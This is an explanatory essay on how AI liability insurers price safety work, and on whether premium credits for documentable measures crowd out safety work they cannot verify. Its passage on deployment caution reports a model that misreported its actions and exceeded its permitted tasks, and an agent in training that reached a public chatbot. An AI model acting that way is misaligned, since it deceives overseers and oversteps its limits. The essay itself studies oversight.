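# Observable safety proxies in AI insurance and the neglect of safety work that insurers cannot verify

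## Liability insurance, moral hazard and the argument in outline

Liability insurance pays the compensation that a person or company owes to others for harm it has caused. The policyholder pays the insurer a premium and normally bears part of each loss. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays itself, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a company has a $1 million deductible and a $50 million limit. If it owes $80 million, the insurer pays $50 million and the company pays the other $30 million. If it owes $800,000, it pays the whole sum.

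A few insurers now sell cover for harm that AI systems cause, and an insurer can charge a developer less for safety measures the developer can document, such as a published safety evaluation, a certificate or a formally adopted safety framework. Economists have reason to worry about such discounts, because people with several tasks tend to move effort towards the one that is rewarded. Some of the work that makes an AI system safer produces nothing an insurer could check, so developers might neglect it. No study appears to have measured whether this happens in AI insurance, so arguments on either side have to rely on theory, evidence from other fields and invented examples.

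### Why cover weakens the incentive to take care

People have suspected liability insurance of encouraging carelessness for about as long as it has been sold. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) recounts that several European countries resisted its sale, in some cases into the twentieth century, and that the Soviet Union banned it completely. Liability insurance spread nonetheless, and by 1990 insurers were making about 93.5% of all payments for tort liability (liability for civil wrongs such as negligence) in the United States.

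Moral hazard is the fall in an insured party's incentive to take care because the insurer bears part of the loss. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, say it arises because the policyholder bears the whole burden of a precaution but, once insured, gets only part of the benefit. A contract that specified every precaution would remove the problem, but nobody can write one. For example, an insurer can stipulate the number of fire extinguishers in a building but not how hard a driver must concentrate.

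In Shavell's numerical example, a precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. It reduces expected liability by $3,000, so an uninsured person who could afford to pay the damages would take it. If that person has full cover from an insurer who cannot see whether he took the precaution, he gains nothing by spending the $1,000, so he doesn't. The risk stays at 10%, and the insurer, expecting this, charges a premium of $10,000.

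### Two standard answers, and what the insurer must know

One answer is to leave the policyholder with part of the loss. If the person in Shavell's example buys only $60,000 of cover, he bears the other $40,000 himself. The precaution then reduces his expected loss by 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, which is enough for him to take it. The chance of a claim drops to 7%, and the fair premium for the smaller policy is $4,200. Shavell shows that a risk-averse person can be better off with this policy than with full cover at $10,000. For this to work, the insurer needs to know only that a loss happened and how large it was.

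Insurers can split a loss with the policyholder in several ways. Deductibles keep the policyholder exposed at the low end, limits at the high end, and coinsurance (a fixed percentage of every loss) throughout (Baker and Swedloff, 2013, *Regulation by Liability Insurance*). In the models that Parra and Winter survey, a deductible is best when care changes the chance of an accident but not its size. When care changes only the size, the best contract is nearly the reverse, with full cover for small losses and partial cover for large ones. AI safety work plausibly changes both. Danzon, however, concluded in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice* that where courts make errors and legal defence is costly, the best malpractice policy probably has no automatic deductible or coinsurance.

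The retained share, the fraction of expected harm that the policyholder still bears, also gives no incentive to prevent harm beyond what the policyholder can pay. Shavell's precaution is worth only $600 to someone with $20,000 in assets, because he can expect to save only 3% of $20,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is far richer, but the harm from a catastrophe could exceed its assets too, and the victims would bear the excess.

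The other answer is to base the premium on care. If the insurer can see the precaution, it can sell full cover and take $3,000 off the premium of anyone who takes it. The policyholder then spends $1,000 to save $3,000. Shavell concludes that insurance in this case does not weaken the incentive to take care at all, because the premium falls by the full reduction in expected loss. But the insurer must know what the policyholder does and how far it lowers the expected loss. Alternatively, the insurer can check after the accident and refuse to pay if the policyholder skipped the stipulated care. The care must then be verifiable, meaning that someone can prove to an outsider, such as a court, whether it was taken.

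### Experience rating and feature rating

Insurers that adjust premiums for how careful a policyholder is do so in two ways. Feature rating sets the premium by what the insurer can observe about the policyholder beforehand, and experience rating sets it by past claims. Insurers usually combine the two. *The Cost of Legal Restrictions on Experience Rating* explains that the insurer makes a first prediction from observable features, then refines it according to whether claims follow.

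Experience rating can reward care that nobody has identified. A driver who concentrates has fewer crashes and in time pays lower premiums, even though no insurer measured her concentration. Parra and Winter add that repeated contracts create this incentive only when the insurer is unsure of the policyholder's type as well as their effort, because a clean record then makes the policyholder look like a better risk. If the insurer already knows the type and only effort is hidden, past accidents do not help predict future ones, and repeated contracts do not improve incentives.

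Insurers have little record of large AI losses to learn from. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a very large loss and another has a 2% chance. The safer developer has a 90% chance of going ten years without such a loss, and the more dangerous one has an 82% chance. An insurer that initially thought it equally likely to be covering either developer would, after ten years without such a loss, be about 53% confident that it was covering the safer one. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare loss.

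Moral hazard is harder to control when losses are new or slow to appear. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that insurers entering a new market prefer to sell small policies and wait for data, which they cannot do where a single event could ruin them. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he probably knows the trade but also has a stake in it. His example of a slow loss is asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to mass lawsuits decades later. After a delay that long, a higher premium comes too late to change the behavior that caused the loss, and a deductible is worthless if the company that owed it no longer exists.

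Insurers therefore have to rely mainly on feature rating, which can be thorough. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and sets premiums partly by an engineering score from those inspections. But insurers can reward only the features they manage to observe, and they lack the usual check on their judgement. Baker and Swedloff argue that insurance prices are credible signals about safety because insurers learn from claims when they have priced wrongly. Where claims are very rare, insurers can keep giving a discount for the wrong feature for years.

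### The argument in five premises

Suppose a developer has one safety team, which must divide its year between evaluations and interpretability research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, and the team publishes the results in a report. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour. The insurer can read the evaluation report. It can also count interpretability papers, but it has no good way to tell whether the team now understands the model well enough to catch a dangerous fault. The insurer offers a premium credit, a reduction in price, for the published evaluations.

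The argument that this could backfire has five premises.

1. Insurers cut premiums for documentable items. They don't always. Baker and Swedloff report that insurers of company directors and officers gave no discounts for specific loss-prevention measures, and that their prices varied little compared with the liabilities they covered.
2. Some work that lowers expected harm is work an insurer cannot verify. Interpretability research stands in for it here; caution about when to deploy a model is another candidate.
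3. The two kinds of work compete for the same people, time or money. If the developer hires extra staff for the evaluations, the interpretability researchers can carry on as before. And if interpretability tools make evaluations cheaper to run, a reward for evaluations might even help interpretability.
4. The credit is large enough to change what the developer does. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who accepted monitoring for a possible discount became 30% safer. A company for which the premium is a minor expense may not respond like a motorist.
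5. The work lost would have prevented more harm than the work gained prevents.

Parra and Winter come close to this argument at the end of their survey. They note that a householder can guard against burglars by locking the doors, leaving lights on, fitting deadbolts or buying an alarm, and that an insurer can contract for some of these more easily than others. They leave the consequences for insurance contracts to future research, and suggest applying Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of agents with several tasks.

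### Neglect is not the same as a rise in harm

The first four premises, if true, support the conclusion that hard-to-verify safety work decreases. The conclusion that total expected harm rises also requires the fifth premise. People who make the argument can easily infer the second conclusion from the first, and some arithmetic shows why they shouldn't.

The example developer's dollar figures are Shavell's multiplied by a thousand. It faces a 10% chance of a $100 million liability, which it could pay. For simplicity, the team can spend the whole year on either interpretability or evaluations, or do neither. Either project costs $1 million. Interpretability lowers the chance of liability to 7%, and evaluations lower it to 8%. When the insurer gives a credit, it passes on its own share of the $2 million that evaluations save on average.

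| Insurance | Developer saves by interpretability | Developer saves by evaluations | What the team does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0m | $2.0m | Interpretability | $7m |
| 60% cover, no credit | $1.2m | $0.8m | Interpretability | $7m |
| 60% cover, with credit | $1.2m | $2.0m | Evaluations | $8m |
| Full cover, no credit | $0 | $0 | Neither | $10m |
| Full cover, with credit | $0 | $2.0m | Evaluations | $8m |

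With 60% cover, the credit leads the team to drop the better project for the one the insurer can see, as the critics fear, and expected harm rises by $1 million. With full cover, the same credit lowers expected harm by $2 million, because without it the developer would have paid for no safety work. The damage a credit can do therefore depends on how much of the loss the developer retains, because the retained loss gave it a reason to fund work the insurer cannot see.

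Trout compares insurance as a whole with no insurance. He calls the result a net regulatory effect if insurance leads to less harm and a net hazard effect if it leads to more. In the full-cover rows, insurance with the credit is worse than no insurance ($8 million against $7 million), but removing the credit would make it worse still, so the credit does not cause the net hazard effect.

Expected harm can also fall when a team neglects work that insurers cannot verify. Suppose a year of evaluations would cut the chance of the loss to 5%, but the team planned to do interpretability instead because its researchers found it more interesting. A credit that persuades the team to switch to evaluations ends the interpretability work for that year and lowers expected harm from $7 million to $5 million. An outside observer would see the same shift of effort as in the harmful case.

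The harmful row of the table depends on a mistake by the insurer, which prices the evaluations by their own effect and assumes that the developer's other safety work won't change. If the insurer foresaw the switch, it would withhold the credit, because developers who claim it have an 8% chance of a loss, compared with 7% for those who don't. A motor insurer with a million policies would find a gap of that size in its claims data within about a year, but an insurer that covers only a handful of frontier developers could take decades to find it.

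## Which AI safety work an insurer can verify

If an insurer cannot tell from claims data which developers are safer, it has to look at what they do. How much it can learn this way depends on the kind of safety work, and on whether the insurer only needs to form an opinion or must also be able to prove it to others.

### Observable, verifiable and contractible

An action is observable if the parties to a contract can see it, verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider, and contractible if they can make a payment depend on it. To make a payment depend on an action, they must be able to describe it in advance and prove it afterwards. Bengt Holmström and Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on such contracting problems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) gives the example of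 a researcher hired to develop a new technology. Nobody can specify at the outset exactly what the invention should be, and a court may be unable to tell afterwards how good it is. Interpretability research is much the same kind of work.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives a more ordinary example. A power plant signs a long-term contract for coal from the mine next door. It needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the parties can't say in advance which will matter. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash. Both sides can see the ash, but the contract doesn't mention it, so the mine may be entitled to deliver high-ash coal. Hart adds that a single investment can be partly contractible. A contract can require the plant to locate beside the mine, but perhaps not to install a boiler that burns that mine's coal efficiently.

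Suppose an insurer sends an engineer to spend a week with a developer's safety team. She asks why a model failed a particular test, and the team traces the failure to its cause and shows her how they would notice if it happened again. She leaves convinced that the team understands its model, and the developer knows she is convinced. The insurer still can't sensibly sell a policy that pays only if "the team understands its model", because after a loss each side would bring its own expert, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

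The insurer can still use what she learned, because it can quote a lower price without proving anything in court. Proof matters when the insurer wants to tie the price to what the developer will do during the coming year, or to refuse a claim because of something the developer failed to do.

A developer that funds interpretability research this year in the hope of a cheaper policy next year can't make the insurer lower the price. The insurer may offer no discount at renewal, and a rival insurer that never sent an engineer to examine the work has no reason to offer one either. Economists call this problem hold-up, and in Hart's theory a party that expects it invests less from the start.

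### Four things to check

An insurer might ask whether a developer did a given type of safety work, how much of it the developer did, how well, and whether it lowered the risk. Each question is usually harder to answer than the one before it.

The safety framework of Anthropic, a frontier developer, is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it at first required evaluations every three months. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes how it checked its own compliance in October 2024. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anyone could establish the delay by checking the dates, but finding the missing techniques took someone who understood evaluations and knew how Anthropic had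 run these ones. The missing techniques were more worrying than the delay because a poorly tested model can look less dangerous than it is, although Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in both cases.

Anthropic then lengthened the interval from three months to six. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the three-month rule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. So an easily checked rule about timing had reduced the quality of the evaluations, which is harder to check. Insurance played no part in this, and a company that relaxes a rule has reason to stress the rule's drawbacks. But critics of premium credits worry about the same effect, and here a developer reports it from experience.

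It is even harder for an insurer to verify that the work lowered the risk. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the policy's third version that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk of misuse is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If a developer with full access to its own model can't tell whether a risk is high or low, an insurer will struggle to tell how much a particular safeguard reduced it.

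### How seven kinds of safety work compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. They apply to an insurer that can read a developer's records in confidence and hire its own experts, but has nobody working at the developer.

| Safety work | Did it take place? | How much? | How well? | Did it lower risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, by staging attacks | Partly |
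| Published evaluations | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Rarely |
| Certificates | Yes | Within the certificate's scope | Partly, if the auditor is good | Rarely |
| Adopting a safety framework | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Interpretability research | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Internal dissent | Partly | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Deployment caution | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | No |

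Security controls are the easiest safety work for an insurer to verify. In 2024, Anthropic planned controls that included requiring several people to authorise access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and automatically patching staff computers. An inspector can examine the settings, read the access logs and hire people to attempt a break-in.

Even so, a company can concentrate on the wrong controls. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In an essay giving his personal views, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that the earlier version led the company to focus heavily on a handful of security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. He worries that Anthropic therefore underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against many threats.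 Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. A standard that a company's own staff interpret differently would be a poor condition for an insurance policy.

Evaluations are easy to count, but an evaluation lowers risk only if someone acts on the result, and the result may be unreliable. A certificate shows that an auditor found the company met a certain standard on a certain date. The insurer can confirm this with one phone call, but it learns only about what the auditor examined. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a comparable outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. Under the policy, the review focuses on procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

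Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have adopted a safety framework similar to Anthropic's since 2023. A credit for merely having a framework would therefore go to careful and careless developers alike, so an insurer would have to read the frameworks and check whether the companies follow them.

Interpretability research is easier to observe than people making the argument about premium credits tend to assume. When a team publishes a paper, an outside expert can judge whether the method works on the models the team studied. A developer can also report what it found inside a new model in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. But an insurer can't tell from the paper or the system card whether the team could catch a dangerous fault in next year's model.

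Anthropic's policy says that, for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, the company plans assessments "meaningfully incorporating" interpretability research. An insurer could check that an assessment contains a section on interpretability, but it couldn't enforce "meaningfully". Anthropic also plans to have people try to defeat its auditing methods. An insurer could ask for a similar test, in which an outside team plants a fault in a copy of the model and the safety team tries to find it. The insurer could write that pass-or-fail result into a contract, though a team that finds planted faults might still miss natural ones.

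An insurer can verify a company's arrangements for internal dissent, but not much about whether dissent changes decisions. Anthropic's policy provides for anonymous reports of violations and quarterly updates to the board about them, and it rules out contract terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The insurer could also ask for the number of reports, but a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to complain. If low numbers earned a discount, managers would have a reason to discourage complaints. Dissent lowers risk when a manager changes a decision because someone objected, and that often happens in a conversation nobody records. A lawsuit may bring out any written messages, but only after the insurer has priced the coverage and the loss has happened.

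### Caution or an unfinished product?

A developer's caution about deployment can be very public. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

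OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra may be evidence of caution, with a date, a cost and a stated safety reason, but insurers and other outsiders can't check the reason. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original press report did not name them.

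The faults were also faults in the product, because someone who hands a long task to an AI system wants it to follow instructions and report truthfully on what it did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. A company that cared only about satisfying customers would face the same choice. This is no reason to doubt OpenAI's account, but a company that hadn't finished its product could have made the same announcement.

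An insurer with access to OpenAI's records could ask for the two evaluations, the scores, and any standard for release that the company wrote down before the tests. If the model failed that standard, the insurer could verify that the company had followed its own rule, but it still wouldn't know how much harm the release would have done. Paying for delays directly would be a mistake, because developers could announce launch dates they never meant to keep. Such payments would also miss a developer that quietly decides not to build a dangerous product, because it would have no delay to show.

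Some safety work leaves records that an insurer can use. On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training and had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An insurer could confirm such response times from logs and charge less to developers that respond quickly.

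### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. The company appears to have replaced restraint with documents, as critics of premium credits would predict.

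However, there is no sign that insurance influenced the change. Anthropic said it made the change because its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It also feared that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, doesn't mention insurance either.

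Anthropic kept some commitments to delay. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own protections fall short of theirs. By July, version 3.4 included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. An insurer would have trouble enforcing any of this, because it all depends on what people at Anthropic believe about their rivals and their own models.

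The old pledge was almost as hard to enforce. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Proving a breach would also have required showing that a model had crossed an ambiguous threshold. Karnofsky writes that the prospect of a costly pause created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Tying an insurance premium to the pledge would presumably have added to that pressure.

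An insurer can easily check that Anthropic has published a Risk Report, but judging the report's quality is harder. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces the reports or roadmaps to be good, and hopes that outsiders will compare companies and shame the worst. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

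An insurer may learn little even from a concrete goal. One goal on Anthropic's roadmap was to launch ambitious research projects on security. In April 2026 Anthropic counted it as achieved because the projects had begun, and replaced it with more detailed goals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its roadmap goals. An insurer could at least check those amounts against payroll and accounts.

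### Two developers with identical files

Alder and Birch are invented developers that look the same to an insurer. They have published the same evaluations with the same scores, hold the same certificate and have adopted frameworks with the same wording. When a test at Alder gives an odd result, someone spends two weeks finding out why, and managers once postponed an unannounced release because a junior researcher was worried. Birch's staff run the tests to fill in the report, and people who raise worries soon learn not to. In this example, Alder has a 1% chance a year of a $100 million liability, Birch has a 3% chance, and Alder's extra care costs $500,000 a year.

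An insurer that thinks each file is equally likely to come from a careful or a careless developer will estimate a 2% chance of a loss for each. Ignoring expenses, it charges each company $2 million for full cover. Alder pays $1 million more than its expected loss, and Birch pays $1 million less. Alder's care prevents $2 million of expected harm a year but doesn't lower its premium, so a manager who looked only at insured costs would stop paying for it. Asking for a longer file won't help if Birch can produce the same extra pages.

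Now the insurer sends its engineer to each company for a week. She correctly judges whether a developer is careful 80% of the time. After a good report from her, the insurer is 80% confident that the developer is careful, and the fair premium is $1.4 million. After a bad report, it is $2.6 million. On average, a careful developer pays $1.64 million and a careless one $2.36 million. Care therefore saves $720,000 in premiums and is worth its $500,000 cost even with full cover. The saving exceeds that cost only if the engineer is right more than 75% of the time. At 70%, it would be $320,000.

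Having an engineer inspect and grade developers also solves part of the legal problem. A contract can set a premium for each grade in advance, because the grade a named inspector gave can be proved in court even though a team's understanding of its model cannot. The insurer has to commit to those premiums, because if every developer became careful in response, the insurer would know that without reading the inspector's reports and would have no reason of its own to keep charging by grade. Developers would also try to impress the inspector by preparing good answers for the week of the visit, which is easier than doing good work all year.

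### What verification costs and how long it lasts

Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and an insurer can pay to verify more. Hart allows for this when he describes some investments as merely costly to contract on. An outside expert costs more than a checklist. Evaluators working inside the company would learn more than a visitor, but they would also see more of its secrets.

Sometimes safety work is hard to verify because it is hard to find anyone to review it. Anthropic's policy sets out a process in which outside reviewers receive an almost unredacted Risk Report and publish their assessment of its reasoning, with a target of 30 days. But the company describes the process as an experiment, because no well-established organisations do this kind of review. If such organisations develop, insurers could use their findings, which would cost much less than investigating each developer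 separately.

A company may also reduce what outsiders and staff can check. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promised them to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The new number is easy to verify, but fewer people may be able to notice that a report leaves something out.

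An insurer that granted a one-year credit for Anthropic's framework when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 would have seen four revisions by 8 July. Two redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic acknowledges "has proven difficult to operationalize". The insurer would need to specify which version earned the credit and decide whether each revision made Anthropic a better or worse risk.

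## What insurers' prices for AI risk depend on

A premium credit for Anthropic's framework is still hypothetical. No rating schedule for a frontier developer, meaning the list of factors an insurer uses to calculate a premium, appears to be public. The evidence on whether insurers lower premiums for items a company can document comes from the policies they sell to other companies, cyber insurance, and proposals for pricing AI risk.

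### Exclusions and silent coverage

Most insurance against AI losses is unintentional. General liability and cyber policies cover these losses because their wording, often older than the technology, doesn't exclude them. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that silent coverage accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, led the report, and its 37 authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers and brokers.

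Under silent coverage, a company gets no discount for being careful with AI, because the insurer set the premium without considering AI. The company's only reason to take care is then the share of losses it pays itself.

Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed with US state regulators to exclude AI losses. CSIS cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April 2026. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers of AI systems, sponsored CSIS's research. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff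 mentioned AI. However, approval only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

When insurers exclude AI losses, premiums no longer affect AI safety, but the moral hazard created by insurance also disappears. A company large enough to pay for the losses itself has a reason to fund any work that prevents them, including work an insurer could not verify.

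A few insurers sell explicit AI cover. Armilla, a specialist firm, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re, which has sold AI cover since 2018, agrees with the customer on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular system and pays if the system does worse. The price presumably depends on how the system performs in tests, so a customer can't lower it just by producing more documents. Beazley's underwriters ask questions about how a company governs its AI.

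### What frontier developers carry

Little is public about frontier developers' own insurance. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report, based on people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models.

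Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. If OpenAI's captive gave OpenAI a discount for publishing evaluations, the money would stay in the same corporate group. The discount would matter only if the captive bought reinsurance from an outside company that charged less because of the evaluations.

Frontier developers also limit by contract what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although the company separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. The cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, but because of it, many losses from OpenAI's models fall first on the businesses that use them. Certificates have begun to matter in the insurance market for those businesses.

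### From an AIUC-1 certificate to an insurance policy

The start-up AIUC already had an insurance policy for AI agents in July 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its standard, AIUC-1, is for companies that sell agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, explains how certification works, and CSIS describes its link to insurance.

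1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has a good deal of discretion over which tools, data and uses the audit covers.
2. The vendor works through more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Some controls address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.
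3. The vendor picks an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The first was Schellman. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests itself.
4. AIUC issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a cautious buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.
5. AIUC makes certification a condition of its insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

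A condition of cover affects a vendor differently from a premium credit. If a vendor needs insurance to win a contract worth $3 million in profit, it will spend up to $3 million to meet the standard, but the condition gives it no reason to exceed it. A vendor that already meets the standard needs to change only its paperwork. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to seek the certificate is that customers ask for it, so vendors may be responding more to the prospect of sales than to premiums.

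Zeltser also says that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls, because those controls involve judgement. Two vendors could both meet such a control by submitting the same policy on harmful outputs, even if only one of them follows it. For the controls that AIUC tests, the vendor's agent has to behave as required, at least on the day of the test.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to be strict, because it loses money when an agent it certified causes a loss.

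That argument is more persuasive the more of each loss AIUC bears. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, along with much of the risk. If AIUC passed on most of its risk, it could win a customer with a lenient certificate and leave reinsurers to pay most of any resulting losses. Reinsurers might then inspect AIUC's work, but they too would need to know how to test agents. Even an insurer that kept all the risk could be strict only about what it knew how to check.

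### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers have largely failed to learn how to reward good security, despite having had more than two decades to do so. Insurers usually assess a customer with a long questionnaire. It may cover whether the company uses multi-factor authentication (a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone), but often doesn't cover how the company has configured it. A company that requires the second check for every account and one that exempts its senior managers would both tick "yes".

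Because insurers can't measure the risk well, they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. More accurate assessments exist, but brokers and customers dislike intrusive ones and can go to a competitor. Insurers also don't know which controls prevent the most losses. Their claims records often don't show what safeguards a company had when an attack succeeded, partly because the lawyers overseeing the investigation don't want to create evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

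Trout and colleagues have a more favourable view, reporting that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, including multi-factor authentication, software that detects intrusions and reliable backups. Both accounts can be true. If an insurer charges 0.1% of revenue, a company with $100 million in revenue pays $100,000, while one with $1 billion pays $1 million, or $750,000 with the full discount. Revenue affects the price far more than security does here, but $250,000 a year could still pay for some security work. An insurer can document all the security measures that Trout and colleagues give as examples.

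Insurers have also become better at checking customers' security. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that they no longer rely only on annual questionnaires, but continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses. They have also agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. So even if insurers reward little at first, they can come to reward documentable safety measures more strongly as the market matures.

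It is less clear that this reduced harm. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may be more careful to begin with, and insurers turn some careless ones away. Trout and colleagues also compare insurers' loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums). Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues credit better security controls and advice, as well as better selection of customers. The loss ratios can't show how much each contributed, and an insurer could lower its claims by picking safer customers without making anyone safer.

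### When prices reward hardly any safety work

If AI insurers follow the early cyber insurers, premium credits will be too small or too rare to divert much effort from safety work that insurers cannot verify. Developers will have too little reason to do safety work of any kind.

The invented developer from the earlier example can spend $1 million on interpretability research, which prevents $3 million of expected harm, or on evaluations, which prevent $2 million. If insurance covers 70% of the loss and the insurer sets the premium by revenue alone, the developer saves $900,000 by doing interpretability research and $600,000 by doing evaluations, so neither is worth $1 million to it. In a market like this, as with full cover, a premium credit for evaluations is an improvement, even though they prevent less harm than interpretability research.

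Trout argues that even crude insurance prices can restrain AI companies, because a company pays more when it deploys its systems more widely. That gives it a reason to limit risky activity, although it gains nothing by making each use of the system safer. The restraint is weaker if the insurer bases the price on revenue, because a company can earn a lot from a safe product or very little from a dangerous one.

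### A formula based on tests

Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to tie prices much more closely to test results. They propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time the system is used, and exposure is the amount of use. The insurer would estimate severity from past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Because claims data is scarce, it would estimate probability mainly from evaluations that simulate normal use. The system factor adjusts for the product's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the industry that uses it. Accumulation accounts for the risk that one fault will cause losses at many customers at once.

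Suppose an agent handles 50 million conversations a year, one in 10 million leads to a claim, and the average claim is $200,000. Expected losses are $1 million a year. Multiplying this by invented factors of 0.9 for the system, 1.2 for the sector and 1.25 for accumulation gives $1.35 million. If profit is 10% of the premium, the premium is $1.5 million. The table shows how four changes would affect the premium.

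| Change | New premium | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations show half the failure rate | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| The agent is in use for nine months instead of twelve | $1,125,000 | $375,000 |
| A new safeguard lowers the system factor to 0.8 | $1,333,000 | $167,000 |
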